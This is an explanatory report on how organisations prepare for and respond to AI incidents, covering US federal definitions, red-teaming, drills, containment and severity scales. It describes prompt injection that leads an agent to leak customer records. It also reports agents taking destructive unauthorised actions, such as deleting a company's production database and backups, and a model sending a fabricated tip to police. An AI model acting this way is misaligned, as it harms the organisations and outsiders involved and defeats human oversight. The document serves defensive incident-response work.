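# AI incident response protocols and red-teaming exercises for the public and private sectors

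## What counts as an AI incident, and what response and red-teaming mean

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use, malfunction or compromise of an artificial intelligence system causes harm or an imminent risk of it. AI incident response means preparing for such events, noticing them, stopping the harm and recovering from it. Companies and government agencies test their readiness by having specialists attack their AI systems (red-teaming) and by walking staff through simulated crises. Most of the vocabulary comes from cybersecurity, where the US government has published guidance on handling incidents since 1991.

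A retailer might connect an AI agent to its customer-service inbox. An agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, accounts or code, often over many steps with little supervision. An attacker emails the retailer a line of hidden text telling the agent to forward a hundred customer records to an outside address. The agent cannot reliably tell its owner's instructions from other text it reads, and it sends the records. Security engineers call this attack a prompt injection.

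In May 2026, an AI agent doing a routine task at PocketOS, which sells software to automotive businesses, ran into mismatched credentials and deleted the company's entire production database and its backups, IT Brew reported in *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* No attacker was involved. The chief executive attributed the deletion to the agent's blanket permission to run deletion commands without asking a person to confirm them.

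### AI as target and AI as source

The retailer needs to shut out an intruder, while PocketOS needs to withdraw a permission and rebuild a database. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes the US government's cybersecurity guidelines, has a working scheme that separates the two cases. Raunak and Cihon (2026) presented it in *AI Incident Management* at a NIST workshop on 14 May 2026.

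In an AI security incident ("AI cybersecurity incident" in NIST's slides), the AI system is the target. Someone without lawful authority endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the system, of other systems it enables or creates, or of the information stored on them. This means that outsiders can read what they should not, someone has tampered with it, or its owners cannot get at it. Examples include prompt injection, model theft, data poisoning (planting bad examples in a model's training data), attempts to infer a model's training data from its answers, and the compromise of a supplier or of the cloud on which the system runs.

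In an AI-caused incident ("AI-induced" on the slides), an AI system's development, use or malfunction causes harm without a breach of its security. Raunak and Cihon include misuse, such as a criminal getting a model's help with a bioweapon or a state running a hacking campaign through several accounts at an AI provider. They also include malfunctions, such as models stating falsehoods as fact, systems meeting the letter of a goal through an unwanted shortcut, chatbots encouraging a user's delusions or self-harm, and operational failures in places like critical infrastructure. The PocketOS incident counts as a malfunction.

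An attack counts as an incident as soon as it imminently jeopardises a system, whereas misuse or malfunction, under the May 2026 wording, counts only once it has caused harm. Raunak and Cihon also left open the option of counting only certain harms, such as those to national security and public safety.

Some events are hard to categorise. Raunak and Cihon list model theft as an attack on AI, but they list training an uncensored version of a model by distillation (learning from its outputs) as misuse. At the same workshop, Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, sorted incidents by the part AI plays in them. AI can be the victim, a deceiver that writes a more convincing phishing email for an attacker or acts as a decoy for a defender, or a force multiplier that runs an attack campaign on its own or helps to detect one. Nelson marked the victim's role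 as meeting NIST's working definition of an attack on AI and the deceiver's as outside it, and asked what guidance would suit an incident in which only the attacker uses AI. If a bank employee falls for an AI-written email, the bank can open a case for an ordinary cyber incident while the company whose model wrote the email opens one for product misuse, each following a different plan.

### Control incidents and near misses

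In October 2026 three US agencies, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defined a narrower class of event in which an AI system is the source. The definition appears in their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a set of ten voluntary practices meant chiefly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. "Super intelligence", or SI, is the current federal term for AI. A recent executive order directs agencies to use it in official communications, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

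A control incident (in full, an "SI control incident") occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. The operator must have set these, explicitly or implicitly, to define the scope of the task or to maintain human oversight. The incident can happen during development, evaluation or use, and it need not affect anyone outside the organisation.

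The word "implicit" in the October definition matters in a case like PocketOS. If the chief executive's account is right, the agent had the technical permission to delete the production database, so perhaps no written rule prohibited it. But a company that gives an agent a routine task does not intend it to delete that database, and the October definition can cover this unwritten limit. The federal definition of a cybersecurity incident fits less well, because it depends on a lack of lawful authority or a violation of law or policy.

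"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed the agent to act. NIST, NSA and CISA regard an agent that obeys a prompt injection as instructed by the attacker. They take the same view of a model that somebody has intentionally backdoored, meaning built to misbehave on a hidden signal. The retailer's leak is therefore an AI security incident, not a control incident.

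This distinction is easier to define than to apply in the first hour of an incident. A responder who sees an agent copying files to an unknown server does not yet know whether a hidden instruction caused it or the agent did it on its own. Responders may have to investigate before they can classify the incident, even though the classification was supposed to guide the investigation.

In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga also criticised the exclusion, calling it a blind spot, and complained that the document addresses laboratories when the damage often falls on others. He counted roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised agent actions that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October 2026, about half of which reached an outside party. His point about victims is stronger than his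 point about prompt injection, which NIST's May scheme already covers as an attack on AI. An organisation that another company's agent breaks into has had a cyber incident and can use ordinary cyber guidance, but NIST did not write the October practices with such organisations in mind.

A near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one. If an agent tries to open a forbidden connection and a firewall rule blocks it, the event would seem to qualify. Near misses are worth recording because they can expose a gap in the controls before it causes harm.

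Control incidents and cybersecurity incidents can overlap, as when an agent breaks into a third party's system with nobody directing it. A control incident can also be unrelated to cybersecurity. NIST, NSA and CISA give the examples of an agent that moves physical machinery without authorisation, contacts outsiders or makes financial transactions. The most extreme case is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. The National Law Review expects the new definitions to shape contracts, insurance questionnaires and litigation, so they may affect even companies that never adopt the voluntary practices.

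### The standard incident cycle

For the actual steps of a response, most of this work leans on NIST's Special Publication 800-61, which first appeared under that number in 2004. Its 2012 edition, revision 2, arranged the work in a circle of four phases. A stolen password shows how they run:

1. **Preparation.** Before anything happens, the organisation appoints a team, keeps logs and decides who may shut systems down.
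2. **Detection and analysis.** An alert shows a login from an unfamiliar country. Analysts check whether it is an employee on holiday or an intruder, and what the account has touched.
3. **Containment, eradication and recovery.** Containment stops the harm from continuing or spreading, so the team disables the account. It then removes whatever the intruder installed and restores the affected systems.
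4. **Post-incident activity.** The team reviews what went wrong, and its findings feed the next round of preparation.

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) replaced that edition as revision 3 in April 2025. Nelson and colleagues explain that the circle suited a time when incidents were relatively rare, narrow in scope and usually over within a day or two, so a separate team could handle them and review them afterwards. Incidents now come often, and recovery can take weeks or months.

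Revision 3 therefore replaces the four phases with the six functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a general scheme for managing security risk. Govern, Identify and Protect cover preparation, which Nelson and colleagues now treat as part of running an organisation and as broader than incident response. Detect, Respond and Recover make up the response. Lessons from every function go into a continuous category called Improvement, and staff often share them as soon as they learn them instead of waiting for a review at the end. Incident response now also involves more people, including lawyers, executives, press officers, human resources and outside contractors alongside the incident handlers.

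The new edition also drops most of the old how-to detail, because Nelson and colleagues judged that techniques change too fast and differ too much between organisations for a single static publication to cover. In its place is a long table of desired outcomes, each with a priority and sometimes a recommendation. Under one entry, organisations should weigh other risks, including AI, when they make decisions about an incident. Readers who need step-by-step instructions must turn to playbooks, which set out the steps and named roles for one type of incident. CISA publishes a set for cyber incidents and vulnerabilities. Organisations can still use the four phases, since revision 3 lets each one use the cycle that suits it best.

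### Response, reporting and sharing

People often use "incident response" for everything that follows a failure, including notifying the regulator. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, argues that confusing these activities leads to badly designed rules. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) separates them as follows.

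| | Incident response | Incident reporting | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | In real time, once someone has identified the incident | After the incident, within a set window | Ongoing |
| Direction | Depends on the case | One way, typically from industry to an authority | Many ways, among all participants |
| Purpose | Containing and repairing the harm | Awareness and oversight for authorities | Collective learning and prevention |
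| Main actors | Internal teams and affected parties | Regulators and oversight bodies | Industry, researchers and government |

In the PocketOS case, response would mean cutting off the agent and rebuilding the database. Reporting would mean formally notifying an authority, if the event met a legal threshold. Sharing would mean warning other companies that an agent with blanket deletion rights may use them.

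The Frontier Model Forum concludes from the table that governments that create a duty to report should also build the capacity to respond, since the duty doesn't provide it. The Forum also argues that companies will say less in sharing forums if what they say can trigger a reporting obligation. It therefore wants near misses and other minor warning signs kept mostly in voluntary channels, and reportable incidents defined narrowly. The Forum's members are among the companies that reporting rules would bind, so its preference for narrow definitions calls for some caution, though the distinction between the activities is sound regardless of who benefits from it.

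Incident reporting and response overlap in practice. Nelson and colleagues place reporting and notification inside Detect, Respond and Recover, and a reporting deadline can easily pass while engineers are still looking for the cause. The Forum warns against setting deadlines on the assumption that the root-cause analysis will be finished.

### Red-teaming, tabletop exercises and live drills

Red-teaming takes its name from military exercises in which a red team plays the enemy. In technical red-teaming, authorised testers, human or AI, try to make an AI system, its safeguards or its monitors fail in order to find weaknesses. In-Q-Tel (2026), an investment firm that serves US intelligence agencies, describes red-teaming as a time-bound evaluation of the risks an AI system poses, and has applied it to a deepfake detector, a language model and hardware that runs outside data centres. NIST, NSA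 and CISA recommend that both humans and AI test an agent's controls before anyone relies on them, but that AI testers not be used in any setting where going out of scope could harm critical systems.

A red team at PocketOS could have found that the agent could delete the database without confirmation, but it would not have found out whether the company knew how to rebuild the database or who would call the customers. Red teams also have limited time, so when one finds nothing, it shows only that those people found nothing with the methods they used in the days they had.

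A tabletop exercise tests the people who would respond to an incident. Participants talk through a simulated incident in their real roles, while a facilitator gives them injects, new pieces of information that force a decision, such as a customer reporting missing records or a journalist calling. In-Q-Tel's version is a 60-minute role-play about a fictional AI system in a high-stakes setting. An exercise like this can reveal that nobody present has the authority to switch off an AI agent, or that the lawyers and the engineers each expected the other to tell the regulator. It cannot show whether the shutdown would work, because participants describe steps such as revoking the agent's credentials without carrying them out.

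That requires a live drill, in which staff carry out the response steps on real or copied systems. They revoke the credentials, replace the faulty model or configuration with an earlier version (a rollback), restore the data and time the whole process. If PocketOS had run a drill that assumed its database was gone, its engineers would have had to find out whether they had a backup that the agent could not reach. Drills cost more than discussions, and a mistake on a real system can cause the outage that staff are rehearsing for. A copy is safer but may differ from the real system in a way that matters. Drills are also poor at uncovering unknown weaknesses, because staff rehearse only the failure that the planners thought of.

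### Where the US effort began

The US work on this dates to July 2025, when the Trump administration called in *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) for AI incident response to become part of existing incident response doctrine and best practices "for both the public and private sectors". The administration said it was worried that AI systems would fail inside critical services or infrastructure.

The plan assigned three tasks. NIST, including its AI testing centre (then CAISI, now CAISSI), was to work with the AI and cybersecurity industries to make standards, response frameworks and response teams' technical equipment account for AI. This equipment includes fly-away kits, the portable gear a team carries to an incident. CISA's playbooks were to change to require an agency's chief information security officer to consult its chief AI officer, its senior privacy official and CAISI. The Defense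 Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence were to encourage responsible sharing of information about AI vulnerabilities.

NIST's May 2026 workshop grew out of its share of this work and drew more than 400 participants, according to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), the notice published with the findings in November. NIST also presents the October practices as progress on the plan, but the revision of SP 800-61 is still to come. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST is considering a Part A on cybersecurity incidents that involve AI systems and a possible Part B on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions, with no deadline for either. Until they appear, an ordinary business whose agent goes wrong has to rely on general cyber guidance and on practices that the agencies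 wrote mainly for AI laboratories.

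## Where a conventional cyber incident plan falls short

A company with a working cyber incident plan already has much of what it needs for an AI incident: a response team, central logs, the authority to cut off access, and backups. The plan falls short where its writers planned for a different kind of event. The current edition of SP 800-61 (Nelson et al.) gives seven examples of a cybersecurity incident, from flooding a website with traffic to tampering with a supplier's software, and every one involves an attacker. According to RockCyber's *AI Incident Response Playbook* (2026), the older four-phase cycle and the federal playbooks that put it into practice are also built around an attacker who steals a password, moves through the network and leaves traces that investigators can follow.

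NIST Internal Report 8621 (NIST IR 8621), which presents the findings of NIST's May 2026 workshop, warns that response cycles built for conventional software "may fracture or be incomplete" when organisations apply them to AI, according to MeriTalk. Some steps need only a longer checklist, while others depend on assumptions that do not hold for a language model.

| Task | What a cyber plan takes for granted | What an AI failure changes | What still holds |
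|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | The inventory lists the machines, software and accounts that matter | Agents hold credentials that nobody listed, and suppliers hold much of the evidence | Appointing a team and settling contracts in advance |
| Detection | An intrusion leaves technical traces | The only warning may lie in what a model reads, writes or does with valid access | Central logs, and ranking alerts by likely impact |
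| Containment | Isolating a machine or account stops the harm | An agent acts through many accounts, and stopping it can break other services | Cutting off access, automatically if need be |
| Forensics | Investigators can reproduce the fault | The same input may give a different output | Preserving evidence and building a timeline |
| Eradication and recovery | Staff can delete the cause and restore a clean copy | The cause may lie in trained weights, and in every backup of them | Testing before a system returns to service |
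| Review | The team can name a root cause | Several explanations may fit the same behaviour | Recording the incident and acting on it |

### Preparation

Responders can isolate only what they know they have. Robert Saul, who runs the Amazon Web Services (AWS) team that helps customers through security incidents, warned in *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems* (2026) that AI systems create credentials that never appear in responders' inventories. These include service accounts, access keys, tokens, the secrets that coordinating software uses, and trust relationships between agents. Security engineers call them non-human identities. If an attacker takes one over, the team cannot tell what it can reach, how it normally behaves or which part of the business will stop if they revoke it.

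The plan may also leave out the right people. In the abstract NIST published for his talk, Saul observed that the engineers who know a model's history may never have taken part in an incident response. Some of the right people work for other companies. ExecutiveGov reports from the workshop findings that model providers, resellers and cloud companies may control the technical records and the means of repair. It adds that participants wanted contracts to include audit rights, duties to notify customers of incidents and commitments to hand over evidence. Such terms would extend existing practice, since SP 800-61 already tells organisations to monitor their service providers and follow contractual rules on sharing incident information.

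### Detection

Under SP 800-61, an organisation monitors its networks, premises, staff activity, suppliers, hardware and software. Tools then filter the events and look for indicators of compromise, the technical traces that suggest an attack. A prompt injection may leave no such traces. *When the Playbook Breaks* (Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues, 2026), a guide by consultants at Deloitte Italy, points out that when an attacker uses prompts to get a chatbot to reveal another customer's data, the network records a successful request like any other.

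In the retailer's case, the mail server would show the customer-service agent sending a message from its own account with valid credentials. Only a record of what the agent had read would show the hidden text that prompted the message. Workshop participants therefore prioritized "reasoning-layer telemetry", records of what happens inside an AI system between a request and an action. Conventional monitoring tools may miss this activity.

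Meghnagi and colleagues recommend three kinds of detector that cover one another's gaps. Pattern rules catch known attack phrases, but an attacker can reword them. Classifiers assess the intent of a prompt or answer regardless of its wording. Behavioural monitoring flags departures from normal use, such as a burst of refusals followed by a successful request, which can mean someone has found a way past the safeguards. For agents, the logs also need shared identifiers so that an analyst can follow one task across several agents and tools rather than see only isolated events.

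A model's written reasoning is weaker evidence than it looks. In TechRadar, the co-founder of Mitiga advises responders to treat an agent's account of itself as an unverified claim and to rely on logs that the receiving systems write and the agent cannot alter. He also notes that the October practices from NIST, NSA and CISA list the model, the software around it, the host and the network as layers to monitor, but omit the identity layer of tokens and permissions through which a deployed agent acts. For that layer, conventional access logs are better evidence than the model's reasoning. He cites a case in which detection took too long. One of Anthropic's models sent a fabricated tip to Philadelphia police on 18 July 2026, and the company said that nobody detected it for 72 days.

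Keeping every prompt and answer creates its own risk, because people type personal and confidential information into AI systems. Meghnagi and colleagues recommend restricting access to these logs, deleting them after a set time and masking personal details where possible. An organisation that keeps no logs to avoid this risk will have nothing to investigate after an incident, because it cannot collect the prompts afterwards.

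### Containment

Conventional containment depends on a team being able to separate the affected component from the rest of the system. SP 800-61 lists examples such as quarantining malware, moving a compromised computer to an isolated network and stopping an infected container (a packaged program that runs apart from others).

If the retailer disconnects the server its agent runs on, the agent's tokens for the mailbox, the customer database and the cloud account remain valid. A copy of the agent on another service, or an attacker who has stolen the tokens, can keep using them. Jobs the agent has already started elsewhere also continue. Kyriakos Lambros, who directs AI standards at the agent-security company Zenity, argued at the workshop that containment has to target what an agent has authority to do rather than its location on the network. The workshop findings also call for more attention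 to revoking credentials.

Response teams already know how to disable an account, but they may not have a list of the agent's accounts or know what will break when they disable them. Saul describes customers who improvise and do more damage than the attacker. They stop an agent halfway through a task, which corrupts the data that later steps need, or return to an older model, which breaks the services that depend on the new one. Teams can avoid some of this damage if they can withdraw one connection in minutes without reinstalling the whole application.

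Wrong information can also remain in use after the system that produced it is shut down. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI risks to critical infrastructure, describes a power-grid operator that uses a supplier's AI assistant. An attacker corrupts a source that the assistant consults. The assistant recommends a plausible but unsafe switching action, and a staff member under time pressure accepts it. Other tools reuse the bad information, so the operator must trace every system that relied on the advice and cannot simply switch off the grid while doing so.

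Workshop participants also worried that attacks and agent failures may move faster than people can react. Speed alone is a poor reason to discard a conventional plan, since SP 800-61 already suggests automating some containment actions. But automated containment needs a trigger, so it will not stop a prompt injection that the system cannot detect.

### Forensics

Investigators normally establish the sequence of events, look for the root cause and test their explanation by reproducing the fault. But a language model usually picks each word partly by chance, so the same malicious prompt can succeed in one session and fail in the next. The model, its instructions or the documents it retrieves may also have changed since the incident. Investigators therefore can't rule out a fault because a few attempts failed to reproduce it, especially if the failure is rare.

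Meghnagi and colleagues recommend replay, which means reconstructing the incident from the logs without running the system again. Lambros wants organisations to capture a "reproducibility envelope" before anything goes wrong. To be useful, the envelope would presumably have to include the model version, its settings, the full prompt, the documents it retrieved and the responses from its tools. Such a record can establish what happened even if nobody reproduces the model's behaviour, but it is less useful for explaining why the model behaved that way.

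Investigators increasingly use AI models to read large volumes of logs, but a commercial model may refuse to analyse malicious prompts because its safeguards misclassify the investigation as an attack. Meghnagi and colleagues advise arranging in advance for access to other models, such as openly available ones running in an isolated environment.

Ordinary evidence handling still applies to AI incidents. SP 800-61 recommends that investigators record their own actions and preserve the integrity and origin of the data they collect. For AI, the October practices recommend that operators also preserve model weights and the environments in which the agents ran, as far as an investigation needs them, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

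### Eradication and recovery

A conventional team removes what the attacker left and restores its systems from clean backups, after checking them for corruption and signs of compromise.

Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and a bad example can affect many of them, so the resulting fault has no separate file to delete. If somebody poisoned the training data, a backup of the finished model contains the fault too, and it will pass an integrity check because the file is the one the developer saved. To remove the fault, the team must find a version from before the bad data entered, if it kept one and knows the date, or train the model again.

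Many AI failures have simpler causes. Withdrawing the deletion rights of PocketOS's agent, for example, required no retraining. For faults in the model itself, Meghnagi and colleagues list remedies that include stricter instructions, stronger filters, narrower access, further training and a newer model. A filter that blocks the known trigger leaves the learned behaviour in place, so it is closer to containment than to eradication. A team that closes the case at that point should record it as containment.

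Each of these changes can alter behaviour that seems unrelated. A model that has learned to refuse one attack may start refusing legitimate customers. Meghnagi and colleagues therefore call for regression testing, which means rerunning a standing set of hostile and ordinary cases after every fix. Software engineers have done this for decades, but the cases a change might affect are harder to predict with a language model than with conventional software.

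### Review

SP 800-61 ends recovery with a written account of the incident, the response and the lessons. AI teams need this account too, but theirs may have to list competing explanations. In *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice*, Turri (2026) explains that an AI system's behaviour depends on its data, components and setting, and that observers struggle to infer causes from what they can see. Turri adds that changes made in response to an earlier incident can introduce a failure.

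According to the abstract of Turri's talk, accounts of AI incidents also tend to lack detail about the systems involved and often come from people who were not there. This affects planning as well as the review of each incident, because planners use collections of such accounts to decide which failures to prepare for.

### Harm without a breach

A cyber plan takes effect when somebody declares an incident. SP 800-61 acknowledges that harmful events can have any cause, including power failures, but covers only those that concern cybersecurity. If an agent with valid permissions ruins a database, or a chatbot gives a customer dangerous advice, the event may meet none of the security team's criteria for an incident. Staff may then treat it as a bug or a complaint and not preserve the logs.

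*AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) presents a 2021 In-Q-Tel analysis of 169 AI incidents that occurred between 1988 and 2021. The analysis classed 95% of them as unintentional, meaning that no attacker took part. A plan that covers only attacks would have applied to just eight or nine of the 169.

The 95% figure is not an estimate of what a company will face today. In-Q-Tel drew its cases from public media, which would inflate the unintentional share because journalists can find a biased or malfunctioning product more easily than a stolen model, whose owner may not know of the theft or may prefer to keep quiet. But companies also keep many ordinary malfunctions to themselves, so the figure could be too high or too low. The period also ends before businesses began giving language-model agents access to their mail and databases, which opened a new route for attackers.

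Later research on similar material supports this caution. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), a study of 962 cases in the AI Incident Database, accepts the criticism that a collection built from news reports teaches little about how implementations fail, and uses the cases to study how companies, victims and lawmakers respond. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), an analysis of 202 privacy and ethical incidents, found that AI developers and users report too few of them. Counts like these also leave out the systems that ran without trouble, so nobody can turn 169 failures into a probability.

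A more recent estimate is consistent with In-Q-Tel's. In TechTarget's *It's time to update incident response for the AI era*, the Gartner analyst Craig Porter predicts that at least 80% of unauthorised AI transactions will stem from breaches of internal policy, such as oversharing information, or from misguided AI behaviour, rather than from malicious attacks. This is a forecast about transactions, so it does not confirm a count of incidents, but it is another reason for companies to widen the criteria for opening a case.

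Even after the team opens a case, the rest of the plan may not fit the incident. If a chatbot has encouraged a user's delusions, the team can shut it down within a minute, but the user will still be ill. The cyber response cycle includes notifying the people affected, but its recovery steps are designed to restore systems and don't address harm to those people.

### Observability and controllability

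The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) offers a way to judge in advance how badly a given system will strain an existing plan. Its AI Incident Response System (AI-IRS) concept adds two criteria to the conventional cycle.

Observability is how well people can monitor, in real time, the basis for an AI system's decisions, its internal state and the flow of its data. It supports detection and analysis. Controllability is how well they can limit the effects of the system's autonomous behaviour as the situation requires. It supports containment, eradication and recovery. Together, the two criteria give four situations.

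| | Staff can control the system | Staff cannot control the system |
|---|---|---|
| **Staff can observe the system** | The ideal: they find the faulty part and stop only that | Limited control: they see the problem but cannot intervene |
| **Staff cannot observe the system** | Limited observation: they cannot find the cause, so they shut down too much | Unmanaged: they can neither see the problem nor stop it |

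In one of the institute's examples, an assistant looks up company documents before it answers, and someone has accidentally included personal information in the document store. If staff can identify and isolate the file, the assistant keeps working; otherwise they may have to turn off the whole system. In another example, an agent that plans production reads a report containing a hidden instruction and ships goods in the middle of the night. The model's developer says the model is working normally, the provider says the command was unexpected, and the customer never learns the cause. In the improved version, a control blocks the shipment while other work continues. The institute invented these scenarios, so they illustrate the criteria but do not test them.

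Full observability is not yet possible because, as Turri notes, explaining a model's behaviour is still an open problem. Logging prompts, retrieved documents and tool calls is more realistic. The institute also proposes that AI infer the causes of incidents and improve the controls, with little human intervention. This might be faster, but that AI would also need to be observed and controlled, and an attacker could plant instructions in the logs it reads.

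The institute attributes the four phases to revision 3 of SP 800-61, but that revision replaced them. The error barely affects the comparison, because the tasks remain.

### Adapting the cycle or replacing it

Lambros thinks the existing incident response cycle still applies to AI, but that agents create specific gaps in detection, containment, recovery and forensics, each of which needs its own fix. He told the workshop that most advice on AI incidents either treats AI as just IT that the existing plan covers or tells organisations to start again with a new model, and he considers both wrong.

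Existing plans need changes, but the case for leaving them alone is stronger than Lambros allows. Much of what went wrong at PocketOS was conventional, since tighter permissions and a backup the agent could not reach would have limited the loss. SP 800-61 already gives high priority to protected and tested backups. Saul says that responding to AI incidents is "not a new discipline", but also that every phase needs rethinking. The retailer's leak shows why, because an unchanged plan might never detect the injection, and investigators who failed to reproduce it might wrongly conclude that nothing had happened.

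Porter argues for a more thorough overhaul because traditional response "no longer scales" when an AI system may have made thousands of decisions before anyone investigates. James Perry, head of incident response at the security company CrowdStrike, told the workshop that existing methods were not designed for AI infrastructure that is short-lived and often keeps no logs. These difficulties are real, but the remedies fit the old response cycle. Porter asks for a shared definition of an AI incident, rules for escalation, better logging and a team that includes lawyers and the owners of the models, all of which an organisation can add to its current plan.

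A separate AI plan would also force responders to choose between two plans at the start of an incident, before they knew whether AI was involved. The Japan AI Safety Institute observes that many AI incidents are first identified as cybersecurity incidents and linked to AI only after further analysis. Hugging Face, a model-hosting company, is on TechRadar's list of outside parties that AI laboratories' agents reached in 2026. It had to respond to an intrusion whether or not it knew that an agent was behind it.

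Repairing the old cycle is therefore the strongest of the three positions and the most common among guidance writers. The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2025), run by a software-security community, describes its response guide as a complement to existing processes. Meghnagi and colleagues see no need to rebuild a programme from scratch, and NIST, NSA and CISA based the October practices on SP 800-61.

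Lambros spoke in a session on attacks against AI, and his four repairs do not address the criteria for declaring an incident, which is where a plan fails when there is no breach. The evidence for the repairs is also thin. Saul says the teams that respond fastest have prepared differently, but he gives no figures. He, Lambros and Perry all work for companies that sell security products or services. No one has yet compared how organisations with repaired plans and those with ordinary ones fare in similar incidents.

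NIST plans to take the same approach to attacks in Part A of its revised SP 800-61, but has not settled whether to add a Part B on misuse and malfunction. Alongside Part A, it plans related guidance on data, models, agents and suppliers, and it may also update its guidance on managing logs (SP 800-92) and sharing threat information (SP 800-150). At the workshop, Nelson asked which incidents would justify new guidance. The retailer's leak is a reasonable example for Part A, as is PocketOS for Part B.

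## How to write the plan, assign authority and set severity levels

A company can fix its cyber plan without waiting for NIST to revise SP 800-61. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry project under the standards body OASIS, has published a detailed template, the *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025). It assigns roles and provides sample playbooks for chatbots, agents and systems that look up documents before they answer. Each company still has to decide how many severity levels to have and what staff may do at each one.

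### Inventory

The plan starts with a list of what the company runs. Participants in NIST's May workshop wanted detailed records of models, data sources, agents, identities, infrastructure and outside dependencies, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. CoSAI adds an owner and a criticality rating for every model in production.

The entry for the retailer's inbox agent would name its owner, model and version, and supplier. It would list every mailbox, database and cloud account the agent can reach, what stops working if the agent stops, and where its logs are. It should also say who can cancel each credential, because a company that holds a credential may not be able to cancel it. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟*, an Arabic summary of an article sponsored by the identity-security company BeyondTrust, describes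 such a case. In October 2026 OpenCode, an AI coding service, told 1.4% of the users of its hosted version that a leak had exposed their access keys for providers such as Anthropic and Google. Some users reported unauthorised charges of up to $1,700 in one night. Only the issuer could cancel a key, through the account holder, who might not have known about the leak.

The inventory should also include test systems. TechRadar reports that in some of the incidents Anthropic disclosed in 2026, a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner left test machines connected to the live internet while the models were told they were in an offline simulation. An inventory that recorded only the intended setup would have wrongly listed those machines as offline, so someone who did not build the test should check the actual connections.

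### Named roles

CoSAI's example matrix covers five tasks. In the table, "decides" means the person answers for the outcome, and "acts" means the person does the work.

| Task | Incident commander | AI engineer | Legal and compliance | Communications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declare an incident | Decides | Acts | Informed | Informed |
| Investigate | Consulted | Decides and acts | Informed | Informed |
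| Take a model offline | Decides | Acts | Consulted | Informed |
| Make outside statements | Consulted | Informed | Decides | Acts |
| Write the review | Decides | Acts | Consulted | Consulted |

A company should replace each job title in CoSAI's matrix with a named person, a deputy and a telephone number. It should also add a column for business stakeholders, who know what a shutdown will break. CoSAI wants them on the team, but its matrix gives them no task. The matrix also omits whoever runs the identity system and can cancel an agent's credentials, so that role needs a column too.

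A company and its lawyers should decide before any incident what evidence to keep and whether the lawyers will direct the investigation. National Law Review points out that the October practices from NIST, NSA and CISA call for preserving model weights and reasoning records, which may conflict with a company's deletion schedules and privacy duties. The practices also do not address legal privilege, the protection that can keep communications with lawyers out of court.

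### Who may stop a system without asking

Under CoSAI's matrix, the incident commander consults the lawyers before taking a model offline. At three in the morning that could take an hour, during which the retailer's agent might send out many more customer records. CoSAI advises companies to clarify who has the authority to disable or roll back a system.

The simplest solution is to match each person's authority to how much they would need to shut down. The analyst on duty may pause one agent and suspend its credentials. The incident commander may take a whole product offline and inform the lawyers afterwards. Neither needs approval, and the plan should promise that nobody will face discipline for a mistaken pause made in good faith. Without that promise, a junior analyst may well delay a pause overnight until a manager is available to approve it.

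Restarting should require more authority than stopping. Under the October practices, a developer starts or resumes training, evaluation or deployment only if senior leadership is satisfied with the level of risk, according to The Vanguard USA. This makes sense where an unnecessary pause delays work by only a few hours but restarting too soon can repeat the incident.

Stopping an AI system in a hospital or a power grid can be dangerous. Japan AISI, the safety institute that proposed the observability and controllability criteria, warns that operators who can't tell how far an incident has spread may suspend far too much. For these systems, the plan should name someone who understands the physical process and describe how staff will work without the AI. It could still give an analyst standing permission to stop an AI assistant from acting while leaving its displays on.

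### Triggers

A trigger is an event that puts the plan into effect. The October practices call for shutdown policies that cover unintended activity, failed controls, and monitors that stop working or are tampered with. Under such a policy, an agent stops when its monitor fails, even if nobody has seen the agent misbehave.

Technical alerts can miss incidents, because an AI system can cause harm without a security breach. CoSAI recommends that companies also collect reports from staff, complaints from users and warnings from suppliers. Customer-service staff need to recognize a complaint such as "your chatbot told my son to stop taking his medication" as a possible incident.

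### Severity levels

An incident's severity level determines who is called and what they may do. CoSAI ranks incidents by severity, the reach of the failure, regulatory exposure and the effect on patients or customers, but does not turn these criteria into levels. Its sample playbook for poisoned training data has a severity score of 75 and an impact score of 60, but an analyst cannot tell from either number whom to call. The October practices also recommend severity scoring, so each developer needs its own scale.

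The following scale is an illustration for a business like the retailer. People called at a lower level stay involved at the higher ones.

| Level | What responders know | Whom they call | What those people may do at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A control blocked an agent's attempt to leave its task | Analyst on duty | Pause the run and save its logs |
| 3 | An agent left its task, but the effects are internal and reversible | The agent's owner | Pause the agent and suspend its credentials |
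| 2 | Harm has reached outsiders, or the company has lost data it cannot quickly restore | Incident commander, lawyers, communications staff | Take the product offline |
| 1 | People are in danger, a critical service is failing, or staff cannot stop the agent | Chief executive and government contacts | Stop every related system that can stop safely |

The retailer's leak and the PocketOS deletion would both start at level 2. Responders can see that the records have leaked or the database is gone before they know the cause. A chatbot that encourages a user to self-harm belongs at level 1, even though only one person is affected and the chatbot's security is intact. A scale based on affected accounts or lost revenue would put this incident near the bottom.

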